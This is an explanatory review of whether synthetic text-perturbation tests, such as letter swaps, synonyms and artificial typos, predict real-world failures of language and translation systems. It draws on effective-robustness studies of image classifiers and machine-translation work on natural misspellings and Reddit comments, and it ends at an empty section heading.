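# Do Artificial Text-Perturbation Tests Predict Failures of Language Systems in Real Use?

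## What is a perturbation test, and what would it have to predict?

A language system is a program that processes text, for example by translating it, searching with it, answering it or sorting it. Developers usually measure such a system on a benchmark, a fixed set of inputs with known correct answers. Benchmark text tends to be tidier than the text people send to a working system, since people often mistype, dictate, write in dialect or raise topics that no benchmark covers. Developers use perturbation tests to estimate in advance how much these differences will reduce performance. A tester changes clean inputs in a controlled way that should not alter the correct answers, then compares the system's performance before and after. A change made by a program or rule is called a synthetic perturbation.

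Four kinds of edit turn up again and again. Here is one question before and after each of them.

| Edit | The question |
|---|---|
| None | What precious stone is a form of pure carbon? |
| Letter swap | What precious stnoe is a form of pure carbon? |
| Synonym | What valued rock is a form of pure carbon? |
| Paraphrase | Pure carbon takes the form of which gem? |
| Distracting sentence | Emeralds owe their green to chromium. What precious stone is a form of pure carbon? |

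Most readers would answer "diamond" every time. The synonym version comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021), which used a program to replace words with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. The other three edits are illustrations of the same practice. The models in the study had to sort questions like this one into 50 types. BERT, an encoder-only model (one that reads text and labels it, usually after training on a single task), scored 90.4 on the untouched questions, 76.5 when the program swapped two neighbouring letters in a word, and 65.7 on a smaller, hand-checked set with synonyms.

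Paraphrasing often does less harm. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to reword the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks. When the vocabulary changed, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 78.64% to 78.56%, while GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, fell from 73.97% to 69.14%. Paraphrasing also did less harm in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), where a model marked students' answers. It hardly affected the model, while synonyms hurt it most, though some of the synonyms had changed what the student meant. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites earlier work on school mathematics in which a single distracting clause that only seemed relevant cut accuracy by up to 65%.

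### Two ways to state the gap

The robustness gap is the drop in accuracy from the original inputs to the changed ones, and testers report it in two ways. Let $A$ be the accuracy on the original test set, or clean accuracy, and $A'$ the accuracy on the changed set.

$$\text{absolute gap} = A - A' \qquad\qquad \text{relative gap} = \frac{A - A'}{A}$$

The absolute gap is the number of additional requests per hundred that fail. The relative gap is the share of its original successes that the system loses. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) and other papers call the relative gap the performance drop rate. Models with different clean scores can rank differently under the two measures, as these figures for typos from Romanou and colleagues show. The relative gaps are calculated from their scores.

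| Model | Clean | With typos | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 73.99 | 7.54 points | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 57.59 | 7.08 points | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 64.65 | 9.32 points | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 34.16 | 9.32 points | 21.4% |

Qwen3 32B loses more points than Llama 3.1 70B but a smaller share of its original score. GPT-5 and the small Llama 3.1 8B lose the same number of points, but for the small model that is more than a fifth of its original score. An operator who wants to know how many extra wrong answers to expect needs the absolute drop, while the relative drop shows how much of a model's skill survives the noise. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes another measure for changes made without hostile intent, Cohen's h, which is a standard effect size for the difference between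 two proportions. A comparison between the test and real use has to apply the same measure to both.

### From the test to real use

Perturbation tests, such as swapping letters in a text, matter because researchers have for years treated them as stand-ins for what happens after release. Moradi and Samwald designed their edits to "simulate realistic scenarios". They applied fourteen kinds of edit to five tasks and four models that newer ones have long since overtaken (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo). They concluded that such edits can help to test "how robust and reliable [natural language processing] systems can operate in real-world settings".

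Twenty participants compared edited texts with the originals. For letter-level edits and a few mild word-level ones, they judged 94% of the texts understandable and unchanged in meaning. For deletions, synonyms, negations and shuffled word order, the figure was 39%, and 49% of those texts no longer made sense. These judgments bear on item validity, which is whether a person can still give the correct answer after the change. The study did not measure whether users make errors of this sort, or make them as often, and its experiments included no text from a working system that could show this.

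Recent papers still justify perturbation tests by appealing to real use. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) motivates its study with the remark that "deployed inputs usually contain typographical errors", or character corruption from scanned text. Passages from a Wikipedia corpus are then edited in six ways, one of which replaces words and word fragments with random items from the model's vocabulary, an error typists don't make. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls its keyboard slips, letter swaps and inserted "um"s realistic. Its limitations section more carefully describes the edits as synthetic, "approximating common noisy-input phenomena rather than sampled from user data". Both papers may be sound as experiments on typos, but their introductions rely heavily on an assumed link to users.

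How far a test result holds outside the test is its external validity. For perturbation tests, "outside" covers at least three different things.

Natural noise consists of errors and irregularities that arise in ordinary use, such as misspellings, slips on a phone keyboard, and mistakes made by a speech recogniser or scanner. Letter-level edits imitate it most directly, but they may put errors in the wrong words or introduce too many or too few.

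A dialect is a variety of a language that a community shares. It has its own regular grammar and vocabulary, so its differences from the standard language are not mistakes. In African American English, "he be working" means that he usually works, and a reader who takes the "be" for a mistake misses that meaning. Testers imitate dialect by using rules to rewrite standard sentences, which assumes that the rules match how speakers write.

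Domain shift is a change in the kind of text a system receives, for example from encyclopedia articles to product reviews, and the new text may contain no errors. A perturbation test compares each altered input with a clean original, but domain shift provides no such pairs, so a lower score on the new text may mean that the text is unfamiliar or that the questions are harder. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) concerns people who go to court without a lawyer, and its first experiment puts typos into legal multiple-choice questions. The typos don't reproduce the shift from exam questions to text such as a tenant's own account of a dispute with a landlord, which may leave out facts that matter.

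### Five claims inside one word

To say that a perturbation test "predicts" failures in use may mean any of five things.

1. *Existence.* A system with a gap on the test also has some gap in use.
2. *Size.* The gap in use is about as large as the gap on the test.
3. *Ranking.* The test puts models in the same order of robustness as real use does.
4. *Same failures.* The inputs, or the types of error, that cause trouble on the test cause trouble in use.
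5. *Repair.* A change that closes the gap on the test closes it in use too.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, but people often cite a study that supports the existence claim as if it settled all five.

The least demanding claim is that a system that does worse on a perturbation test will also do at least slightly worse in real use. This is plausible because a system that suffers from one kind of damage will often suffer a little from another, but it can be false. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B 100 school mathematics problems. It solved 95 in clean form and 79 after letter swaps, but 93 when a program replaced words with similar-sounding ones, as a speech recogniser might, and 91 when the program imitated scanning errors. The sample is small and these imitations are also synthetic, but the results suggest that a developer who tested only letter swaps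 would overestimate the loss from speech input.

The size of the gap is harder to predict, because the tester chooses how much noise to add. Across the four smaller open models in the same study, average accuracy on the mathematics benchmark was 61.9% when keyboard slips affected 5% of words and 19.1% when they affected 30%. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) alters up to half the words of a question and describes this as "simulating potential real-world distortions". A tester can produce almost any gap by changing the amount of noise, and only a count of real users' errors can show which amount is realistic. The type of error also matters. Moradi and Samwald also tried replacing words with common misspellings from a list on Wikipedia. BERT lost 32 points on the question-sorting task, compared with 12 to 14 for random edits such as insertions, deletions and swaps. Part of that difference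 may come from which words the list covers or how many the program replaced, so it doesn't show that real misspellings are always worse, but it does make random edits a doubtful way to measure the size of the gap.

A test can get the sizes wrong and the ranking right. If every model lost half as much in use as on the test, the test would overstate the damage and still pick out the sturdiest model. Image recognition offers a well-known case of large drops with an orderly pattern: in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), programs that label pictures scored markedly worse on newly built test sets, but those with higher original scores tended to lose less. (Such patterns are the reason for measuring effective robustness, accuracy on changed or unfamiliar data beyond what clean accuracy would lead one to expect.)

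Perturbation tests often change how models rank. Of the four models Moradi and Samwald tested, ELMo scored lowest on clean questions (84.8) but highest when a stray letter was inserted (80.4). Romanou and colleagues found that a single edit changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. These results are a good reason not to choose a model on clean scores alone. But they do not show that the new ranking would hold in real use, and a buyer who relied on it could end up with the worse model.

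A perturbation can leave a model's average accuracy almost unchanged while changing its results on many individual questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed long stretches of invented non-words in front of benchmark questions. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, but accuracy on individual questions rose or fell a great deal. With Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the worst-affected tenth lost 53.2 points on average. The affected questions also differed between models, and on one benchmark the average correlation between models' changes was 0.00. Chance alone does not explain these results, because Zhang and colleagues ran each question twenty times with the non-words and twenty times without, then subtracted the change expected from random variation. Tran (2026) gives a smaller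 example in *perturber*, which is still in progress. Swapping easily confused words left each model's average almost unchanged, while about fifty answers changed.

The type of error matters here as much as the individual question. Zhu and colleagues tested models on mathematics problems that the models had solved in clean form. The models got 77% of the problems wrong when a letter swap fell within a number, and 33% wrong when it fell elsewhere. A test that spreads typos evenly will therefore produce different failures from those seen by users who check their numbers but not their spelling, even if the number of typos is the same.

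Developers use perturbation tests to decide what to fix, so it matters whether the tests predict which repairs will work. Zhu and colleagues ran a spell-checker on the text before Llama 3.1 8B read it. This recovered some of the loss from keyboard slips and made results slightly worse after letter swaps, but with 100 questions per condition, each effect amounted to four answers or fewer. Asking the model to correct the text had much clearer effects. It recovered half of the lost accuracy on mathematics problems with keyboard slips. On yes-or-no questions about a passage with the same kind of slip, it lowered the score from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote parts of the passage on which the answer depended.

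## How can one check whether one kind of robustness predicts another?

Of the five claims, the one about ranking is the easiest to test. A researcher scores many models on both a perturbation test and natural data, then calculates how closely the two sets of results are related, usually with Pearson's correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the two results rise together along a straight line, and at 0 they have no linear relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one result that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters unexplained.

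The method requires dozens of models that do the same task, plus natural data labeled with correct answers. Image recognition has had both for years, and much of the most careful work comes from that field. In those studies, the perturbation test adds blur, grain or artificial snow to existing photographs. The natural data are unaltered photographs gathered in a new way, in new places or in worse conditions.

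### Why raw scores mislead

A better model usually scores higher on clean data, on artificially damaged data and on natural data. Scores on the last two therefore correlate across models, even if resistance to artificial damage contributes nothing to performance in use. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability in a primary school because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons.

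Adjusting for clean accuracy can greatly lower the correlation between two kinds of robustness. Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between image classifiers' accuracy under changes of brightness, hue or saturation and their steadiness from one video frame to the next. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, adjusted for clean accuracy and found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5 for similar measures. They also used video frames that people had checked one by one, which may explain part of the difference.

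Comparing drops in accuracy instead of scores helps only partly, because the size of the drop also depends on clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues imagine one model that scores 80% on clean data and 75% on shifted data, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point better on the shifted data, but it looks less robust because it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Drops also depended on clean accuracy when image classifiers were tested on ImageNetV2, a rebuilt version of the standard ImageNet test set. A fair comparison has to account for how much an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy would have lost.

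### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues call the answer effective robustness. For a model $f$, let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be its accuracy on the clean test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that one would expect of an ordinary model whose clean accuracy is $x$. Then

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

A model with $\rho = 0$ does as well on the shifted data as expected from its clean score, and a model with a positive $\rho$ does better than expected.

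To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues took only what they call standard models, which had learned from the usual ImageNet training set without any technique meant to make them robust. (Including the robust models would have raised the baseline and hidden some of their advantage.) They converted each accuracy to its log-odds, $\mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, fitted a straight line through the converted pairs, and read the expected accuracy off the line:

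$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x)) = a \cdot \mathrm{logit}(x) + b.$$

Converting accuracy to log-odds stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 90% to 95% halves a model's errors and counts for nearly four times as much on this scale as going from 50% to 55%. Taori and colleagues chose log-odds because it gave the best straight lines. The line accounted for practically all the variation among standard models on ImageNetV2 ($r^2 = 1.00$ after rounding), and for between 83% and 95% on the three other natural test sets they converted this way.

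Here is the two-model example again, with an invented line ($a = 0.78$, $b = -0.33$) to supply the expected scores.

| Model | Clean | Shifted | Drop | Expected on shifted data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 68% | +7 points |
| Second | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 80% | −4 points |

The second model still has the higher score on the shifted data. Effective robustness measures how well a model does beyond what its general skill predicts, so a model can improve on it by losing general skill. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy from applying a robustness technique to a given model. A useful technique should raise both measures.

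### What 204 image classifiers showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included 38 types of image corruption, each at five strengths, and adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes calculated to mislead a particular model. They then checked whether models that resisted these changes also had effective robustness on natural photographs. They excluded the standard models from this check because those models define the baseline.

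| Natural test set | Correlation with image corruptions | Correlation with adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (ImageNet rebuilt) | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (single video frames) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust (single frames from YouTube) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation. The mismatch is easier to see in individual models. An ordinary ResNet-50, a common image classifier at the time, scored 76.1% on clean images and averaged 41.6% under corruptions. A ResNet-50 trained on images distorted with two methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, scored 75.8% on clean images and 58.3% under corruptions. It gained nearly 17 points on the synthetic test, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose by only 0.7 points.

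These results bear on ranking and repair, but they don't contradict the existence claim, because almost every classifier lost accuracy on both the synthetic and the natural sets. A developer who saw a drop under artificial blur and expected some drop on new photographs would have been right. But the developer would have been wrong to assume that the classifier with the smallest drop under blur would also lose the least accuracy on new photographs, or that training on distorted pictures would fix the problem.

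The exceptions came from adversarial training, in which a model is trained on pictures altered to mislead it. It brought clear gains when the natural change was a small movement between neighbouring video frames, and the testers counted a model's worst answer within a run of similar frames. Adversarially trained models had average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other, and resistance to attacks correlated with effective robustness at 0.84 and 0.70. This makes some sense, since both tests measure whether a model keeps its answer when the picture barely changes. But the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 still scored on average 8.5 points lower than the ordinary version on the first set of videos and 0.7 points lower on the second, because they had lost more accuracy in training than their steadiness made up for.

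Some single corruptions also predicted better than the average of all of them. Changes in brightness and saturation correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 at 0.56 and 0.55 when the testers stored the corrupted pictures as compressed files, but at only 0.34 and 0.35 when they applied the same corruptions in memory. No single corruption did well on every natural set. Changes in contrast had a weak positive correlation on ImageNetV2 but a correlation of −0.61 on one of the video sets. With dozens of corruptions and seven natural sets, a few high correlations are also likely to occur by chance.

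Even when a corruption test predicts failures in real use, training a model on that corruption may not reduce them. Taori and colleagues tested an image model trained on pictures with altered saturation. It lost 1 point of accuracy when saturation changed, while an ordinary model lost 12. On video, however, it lost 18 points and the ordinary model lost 19.

### Choosing the corruptions better

One response is that the standard selection of corruptions is badly composed. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for overlap among 40 corruptions. They counted two corruptions as overlapping if training a classifier on either one also made it more robust to the other. This produced six groups, roughly covering categories such as blurs, lighting, colour and changes of position. They then assembled thousands of tests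 at random and compared each with five natural test sets, using 21 classifiers.

Tests with more varied corruptions correlated better with the natural sets. Tests of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.668 when all six came from two groups, and 0.716 when each came from a different group. Tests that took three from every group reached 0.748. Taking more corruptions from some groups than from others lowered the average, to 0.680 in the most unbalanced tests. The better of the two established benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, averaged 0.702. On ImageNetV2, though, both established benchmarks had higher correlations (0.857 and 0.920) than the new selection (0.785), and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

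Those figures are far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions on ImageNetV2, most likely because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy. They report checking that the models' clean accuracies were comparable. But their set runs from the small ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 trained on a huge collection of extra images, and Taori and colleagues list clean accuracies of 69.8% and 84.2% for models of those two kinds. General skill could therefore produce much of the correlation. The advice to vary the corruptions and keep the groups balanced is sensible, and this objection weakens it less than it weakens the absolute figures, since every selection was tested on the same 21 models. The analysis would be worth repeating with effective robustness.

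### Rebuttals and later work

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the conclusion that synthetic tests are poor predictors of robustness to natural change. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every technique that helped against artificial corruptions also helped with real blur. They also built ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on clean images stayed at about 8%, so better general accuracy can't explain the gain.

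Other results in the same paper point the other way. A shopfront classifier trained on North American street images had an error rate of 27.2% on images from that region and 56.7% on images from France, and the best training method reduced the French error rate only to 55.4%. No method helped much on clothing photographs taken from new angles or distances either.

Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their own collection and confirmed the gain, measuring about 10 to 11 points of effective robustness, but found none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The two groups mostly agree about the facts but disagree about which natural changes matter. In both sets of results, training on distorted pictures helps when the natural change also affects texture and fine detail, as blur and embroidery do, but does little when the objects themselves are different.

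However, a synthetic change can share a name with a natural one and still predict its effects poorly. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied programs that label every pixel of a street scene. Artificial snow predicted scores in real snow well (a correlation of 0.867), but artificial fog predicted scores in real fog poorly (0.349), and artificial frost predicted real-fog scores better (0.680). Artificial brightness changes correlated with real night-time scores at only 0.270. They conclude from the overall correlation of 0.759 that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy. They used raw scores, so that conclusion is open to the objection about general skill, and the contrast between snow and fog is more informative.

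*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) is the largest follow-up by number of models. It trained more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of image datasets, using one dataset in each pair for training and the other as unfamiliar data. Error on corrupted images correlated strongly with error on unfamiliar ones, but it added little to what clean accuracy already predicted. The best predictor was accuracy on another dataset of real, unfamiliar images, which did add information beyond clean accuracy.

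Wenzel and colleagues also found a problem with effective robustness. Clean and shifted accuracy fell along a clear line for only some of the pairs. For others, models with nearly identical clean accuracy had very different shifted accuracy, all the models failed on the shifted data, or there was no visible pattern. In these cases there is no dependable $\beta$, so a model's distance from a fitted line means very little.

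### Statistical traps

Even with the right adjustment, a correlation can come out too high or too low for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness.

Correlations computed from few models are imprecise. A correlation of 0.75 from 21 models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89, so small differences between two tests' correlations deserve little weight, though comparing both tests on the same models narrows the uncertainty somewhat. With a little over a hundred models, a correlation of 0.24 has an interval of about 0.05 to 0.4. The real uncertainty is greater than these intervals suggest, because many of the models are variants of one design and don't count as independent evidence.

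A test's correlation with natural results tends to be lower when the models are all about equally robust, because there is little difference to predict. Suppose a test correlates with natural results at 0.8 across a wide range of models. Among models whose test scores have half the spread, the expected correlation is about 0.55, even though the test is the same. This problem affects comparisons among the few best models on the market and comparisons on benchmarks where every model scores close to 100%.

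A model's gap on natural data may be smaller than the error in measuring it. Most of the classifiers that Taori and colleagues list are within one point of the expected line on ImageNetV2. The set has 10,000 images, so a score of 70% has a sampling error of about 0.9 points either way. Some of that error cancels because all the models are tested on the same images, but the differences that the synthetic test has to predict are still very small. If half of the variation in the natural results were noise, a true correlation of 0.34 would appear as 0.24. The gap may also come partly from how the test set was built. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting for biases in image selection reduces the drop on ImageNetV2 from between 11 and 14 points to 3.6.

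When a test set is built from examples that a model got wrong, correlations with it partly measure how much other models resemble that one. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while among stronger ones each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Because the curve bends sharply at ResNet-50, a single straight line fits badly on both sides. Taori and colleagues fitted two lines instead and found no correlation with either kind of synthetic test. They also cite Swag, a commonsense language test that was filtered against existing models. The best model initially scored 59% and a human expert 85%, but two months later BERT scored 86%.

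### From images to text

Language models need the same adjustment for clean accuracy, because the reason for it is arithmetic and doesn't depend on images. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied it to more than 350 models and 16 sets of questions. Two training methods meant to improve robustness brought no noticeable gain. Models working from a prompt, with no task-specific training or only a few worked examples, did better on unfamiliar questions than expected from their clean scores. A baseline fitted to BERT-style models would therefore overstate a chatbot's robustness, so comparisons should separate the two kinds or fit a line for each. The study had no perturbation test, so it can't show whether robustness to typos or synonyms predicts other kinds of robustness.

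Figures from image recognition, such as the correlation of 0.24 between blur and new photographs, cannot be used as estimates for typos and real messages. The image classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, and most learned from one curated collection of photographs. Large language models learn from web text, which already contains misspellings, slang and dialect. In tests by Taori and colleagues, only larger and more varied training data improved effective robustness on several of the natural sets, and the gains were small and inconsistent. Language models may therefore behave differently.

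"Clean" data is also harder to define for text. Taori and colleagues had an obvious reference point, the ImageNet test, because their standard models were all trained on ImageNet. Chatbots have no such reference point. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) attributes this difficulty partly to the lack of an agreed model of what natural language normally looks like. A tester can still choose a benchmark as the reference, but every model's effective robustness will then depend on that choice.

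Invalid test items are also a bigger worry with text than with images. People label the original ImageNet pictures and the rebuilt set about equally well, so Taori and colleagues could treat the classifiers' drop in accuracy as a failure of the classifiers. Replacing a word in a text can change the right answer, as Moradi and Samwald's participants noticed, so a model marked wrong on such an item may have read it correctly. Unless people check the edited items, these errors will weaken the test's correlation with real use or create a false one.

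The image studies suggest that an artificial test is more likely to predict failures when it resembles the real change. Swapped letters resemble real misspellings roughly as artificial blur resembles a shaky photograph, so a typo test has its best chance of predicting failures on misspelled text. Swapped letters are much less like a change of dialect or subject, just as artificial blur is much less like a street of French shopfronts.

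## Do artificial typos predict how translation systems handle real misspellings?

Researchers have run the same machine translation systems on artificial typos and on misspellings that people really made, so typo tests can be checked directly against real errors. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, set up the comparison that later studies build on. They damaged the text of TED talks in French, German and Czech in several ways and had three systems translate it into English.

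All three systems are older than today's large language models. Char2char reads text letter by letter, and Nematus, a popular toolkit, reads fragments of words. Belinkov and Bisk trained the third system, charCNN, themselves. It reads whole words but computes its representation of each word from the letters. Only charCNN had a French version. There were four kinds of synthetic noise.

| Noise | What the program does | "noise" becomes |
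|---|---|---|
| Swap | Exchanges two neighbouring letters inside the word | nosie |
| Middle random | Shuffles all letters except the first and last | nisoe |
| Fully random | Shuffles all the letters | iones |
| Keyboard typo | Replaces one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard | noide |

The program damaged every word it could. (Swaps and middle shuffles need words of at least four letters.)

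Misspelled texts with good translations would have been the ideal source of real errors, but Belinkov and Bisk had no such collection, so they compiled lists of misspellings from corrected text. The French list came from Wikipedia's edit history, the German one from Wikipedia and the writing of language learners, and the Czech one from essays by non-native speakers. They then replaced every word in the talks that had a misspelling on the list, picking one at random where there were several. This changed between 40% and 51% of the words in the test talks.

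This "natural" noise is therefore partly artificial, because people made the errors but a program decided where they went and how many there were. Few writers misspell two words in five. Choosing errors at random also gives rare misspellings the same weight as common ones and ignores the surrounding sentence. The German list covered only 1,344 words, and among German words longer than four letters the share with an error fell to 25%, so much of the noise fell on short, common words.

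### Three systems, two rankings

Belinkov and Bisk scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how much of a system's wording also appears in a human translation of the same text:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the system's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the human translation, and $B$ is a factor below 1 that penalises output shorter than the human translation. If the human wrote "The train leaves at noon" and the system wrote "The train departs at noon", four of the system's five words and two of its four word pairs match, but none of its three-word sequences do, even though the translation is good. Researchers therefore compute BLEU over a whole test set, and a score is hard to interpret without comparing it to other scores on the same text.

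| Language and system | Clean | Swaps | Keyboard typos | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 3.90 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 2.94 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

Every system that lost quality on the artificial noise also lost quality on the real errors, so the artificial tests correctly predicted that real errors would cause some loss. The sizes of the losses did not match, but the swaps also damaged more words than the lists of real errors could.

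In German, letter swaps rank the three translation systems in the same order as real errors, with charCNN first and Nematus last. In Czech, the order on real errors is the reverse of the order on swaps, so choosing by the swap test would mean choosing charCNN, the worst of the three on real errors.

Part of the Czech reversal occurs because Nematus started almost four points ahead on clean text. Calculating each system's loss from the same scores, as a percentage of its clean score, removes that advantage. On Czech swaps, charCNN lost 75%, char2char 85% and Nematus 90%. On real Czech errors, they lost 61%, 56% and 60%. The systems differed much more in their robustness to swaps than to real errors. The German agreement also weakens on this measure, since char2char lost slightly less than charCNN to real errors (58% against 60%) but clearly more to swaps.

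Three systems in two languages are too few to settle a question about ranking. The Czech scores on real errors are within two points of each other on about a thousand sentences, and a different set of talks might change their order. charCNN also had an advantage unrelated to spelling, because it was trained on TED talks and the other two systems were used pretrained.

### Training on artificial typos

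In a clearer test of the repair claim, Belinkov and Bisk retrained charCNN on damaged copies of its training text and then tried it on every kind of noise. These are some of the French results.

| French system trained on | Clean | Keyboard typos | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.54 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Full scrambling and keyboard typos | 39.23 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
| Real errors | 28.77 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
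| All three kinds of noise | 36.97 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

After training on scrambling and keyboard typos, the system scored 38 to 39 on all four synthetic noises, almost as well as on clean text. It gained 30 points on keyboard typos but only 1.3 on real French misspellings, so a developer who ran only the keyboard test would have greatly overestimated the improvement on real errors.

The score of 36.00 for the system trained on real errors probably overstates how well it handles real misspellings. The training and test errors came from the same list, which has fewer than three misspellings per word on average, so the system could learn many of them as extra vocabulary. It also did much worse on clean text.

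To see why the synthetic training carried over so badly, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. They attributed 34% to pronunciation, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% to missing letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". The remaining third included letter swaps such as "Eltren" for "Eltern", wrong verb forms and inserted letters. None of the four types of synthetic noise deletes letters or imitates misspellings based on pronunciation. With only about 40 errors, the true share of either main type could be from about 20% to 50%, but both were clearly common.

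Their analysis suggests an experiment that adds the missing kinds of error. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) did roughly that in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, using a newer type of system, the same three languages and real errors from similar sources. They left 60% of the training words unchanged and divided the rest equally among deletions, insertions, random substitutions and swaps. When the test contained as many real errors as the lists allowed, the German score fell from 34.20 to 12.49, and noise training raised it to 23.34, recovering half of the loss. French recovered 28% of its loss and Czech 21%.

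Karpukhin and colleagues then removed one kind of edit at a time from the German training. The score dropped from 23.34 to 14.96 without deletions and to 18.81 without insertions. Leaving out swaps lowered it by only 0.27 points. French and Czech showed the same trend.

The two studies therefore agree more than their main results suggest. Training on artificial typos helps with real misspellings when the typos include the kinds of error people make, and Belinkov and Bisk's noises lacked the most useful kind. The amount of noise may matter too. Karpukhin and colleagues kept most words clean and added new errors on each pass through the text, whereas Belinkov and Bisk used one fixed copy with as many errors as each method allowed. Karpukhin and colleagues didn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the kind of error, although the experiment with deletions suggests that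 the kind of error explains much of the difference in results.

The large gains also came on texts that few people would write. When 2.4% of the German words contained a real error, the system trained without noise lost only 1.5 points. Noise training recovered 0.2 of those points and lowered the score on clean text by 0.7. It helped more in French, recovering about half of a 2.3-point loss when 3.3% of the words had errors.

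### From misspelled words to Reddit comments

Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their system on MTNT, a collection of text with no artificial errors added. Michel and Neubig (2018) built it from Reddit comments, which professional translators then translated. To find unusual comments, Michel and Neubig required each English or French one to contain at least one word missing from a large body of clean text and to be statistically unlikely given that text. The test set has about a thousand sentences for each direction of translation.

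The noise training made no significant difference on these comments. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English.

The most likely explanation is that the comments don't contain many typos. Michel and Neubig ran the English ones through a spell-checker and found 2.18 spelling errors per 100 words, ten times the rate in a standard set of news articles but far below the 40% or so in the word-replacement tests. Much of the difficulty comes from slang such as "tbh", words borrowed from other languages, dropped words, emojis and site jargon such as "upvote". Some of the odd spellings are also deliberate. French commenters shorten "catholique" to "catho", and deleting an occasional random letter doesn't prepare a system for that. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019), which reports on a translation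 contest that used MTNT, likewise describes the dataset's difficulties as a mixture of spelling variation, grammar errors, domain shift and stylistic word choice.

Michel and Neubig improved their translation system by briefly training it further on Reddit comments, which raised its score from 21.77 to 29.73 for translation into French and from 23.27 to 30.29 for translation into English. The system still translated the noisiest sentences poorly. For example, when one commenter asked whether it was bad to miss sulking in the metro, it produced "I do not want to be in the metro, it's serious?"

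Training on artificial noise can help somewhat with naturally noisy text if the noise imitates more than typing slips. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) added several kinds of irregularity typical of social media to clean training text, and also tried a method that learned to imitate the noisy text from data. This training recovered part of the quality the system had lost on naturally noisy text.

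### Do the results hold for newer systems?

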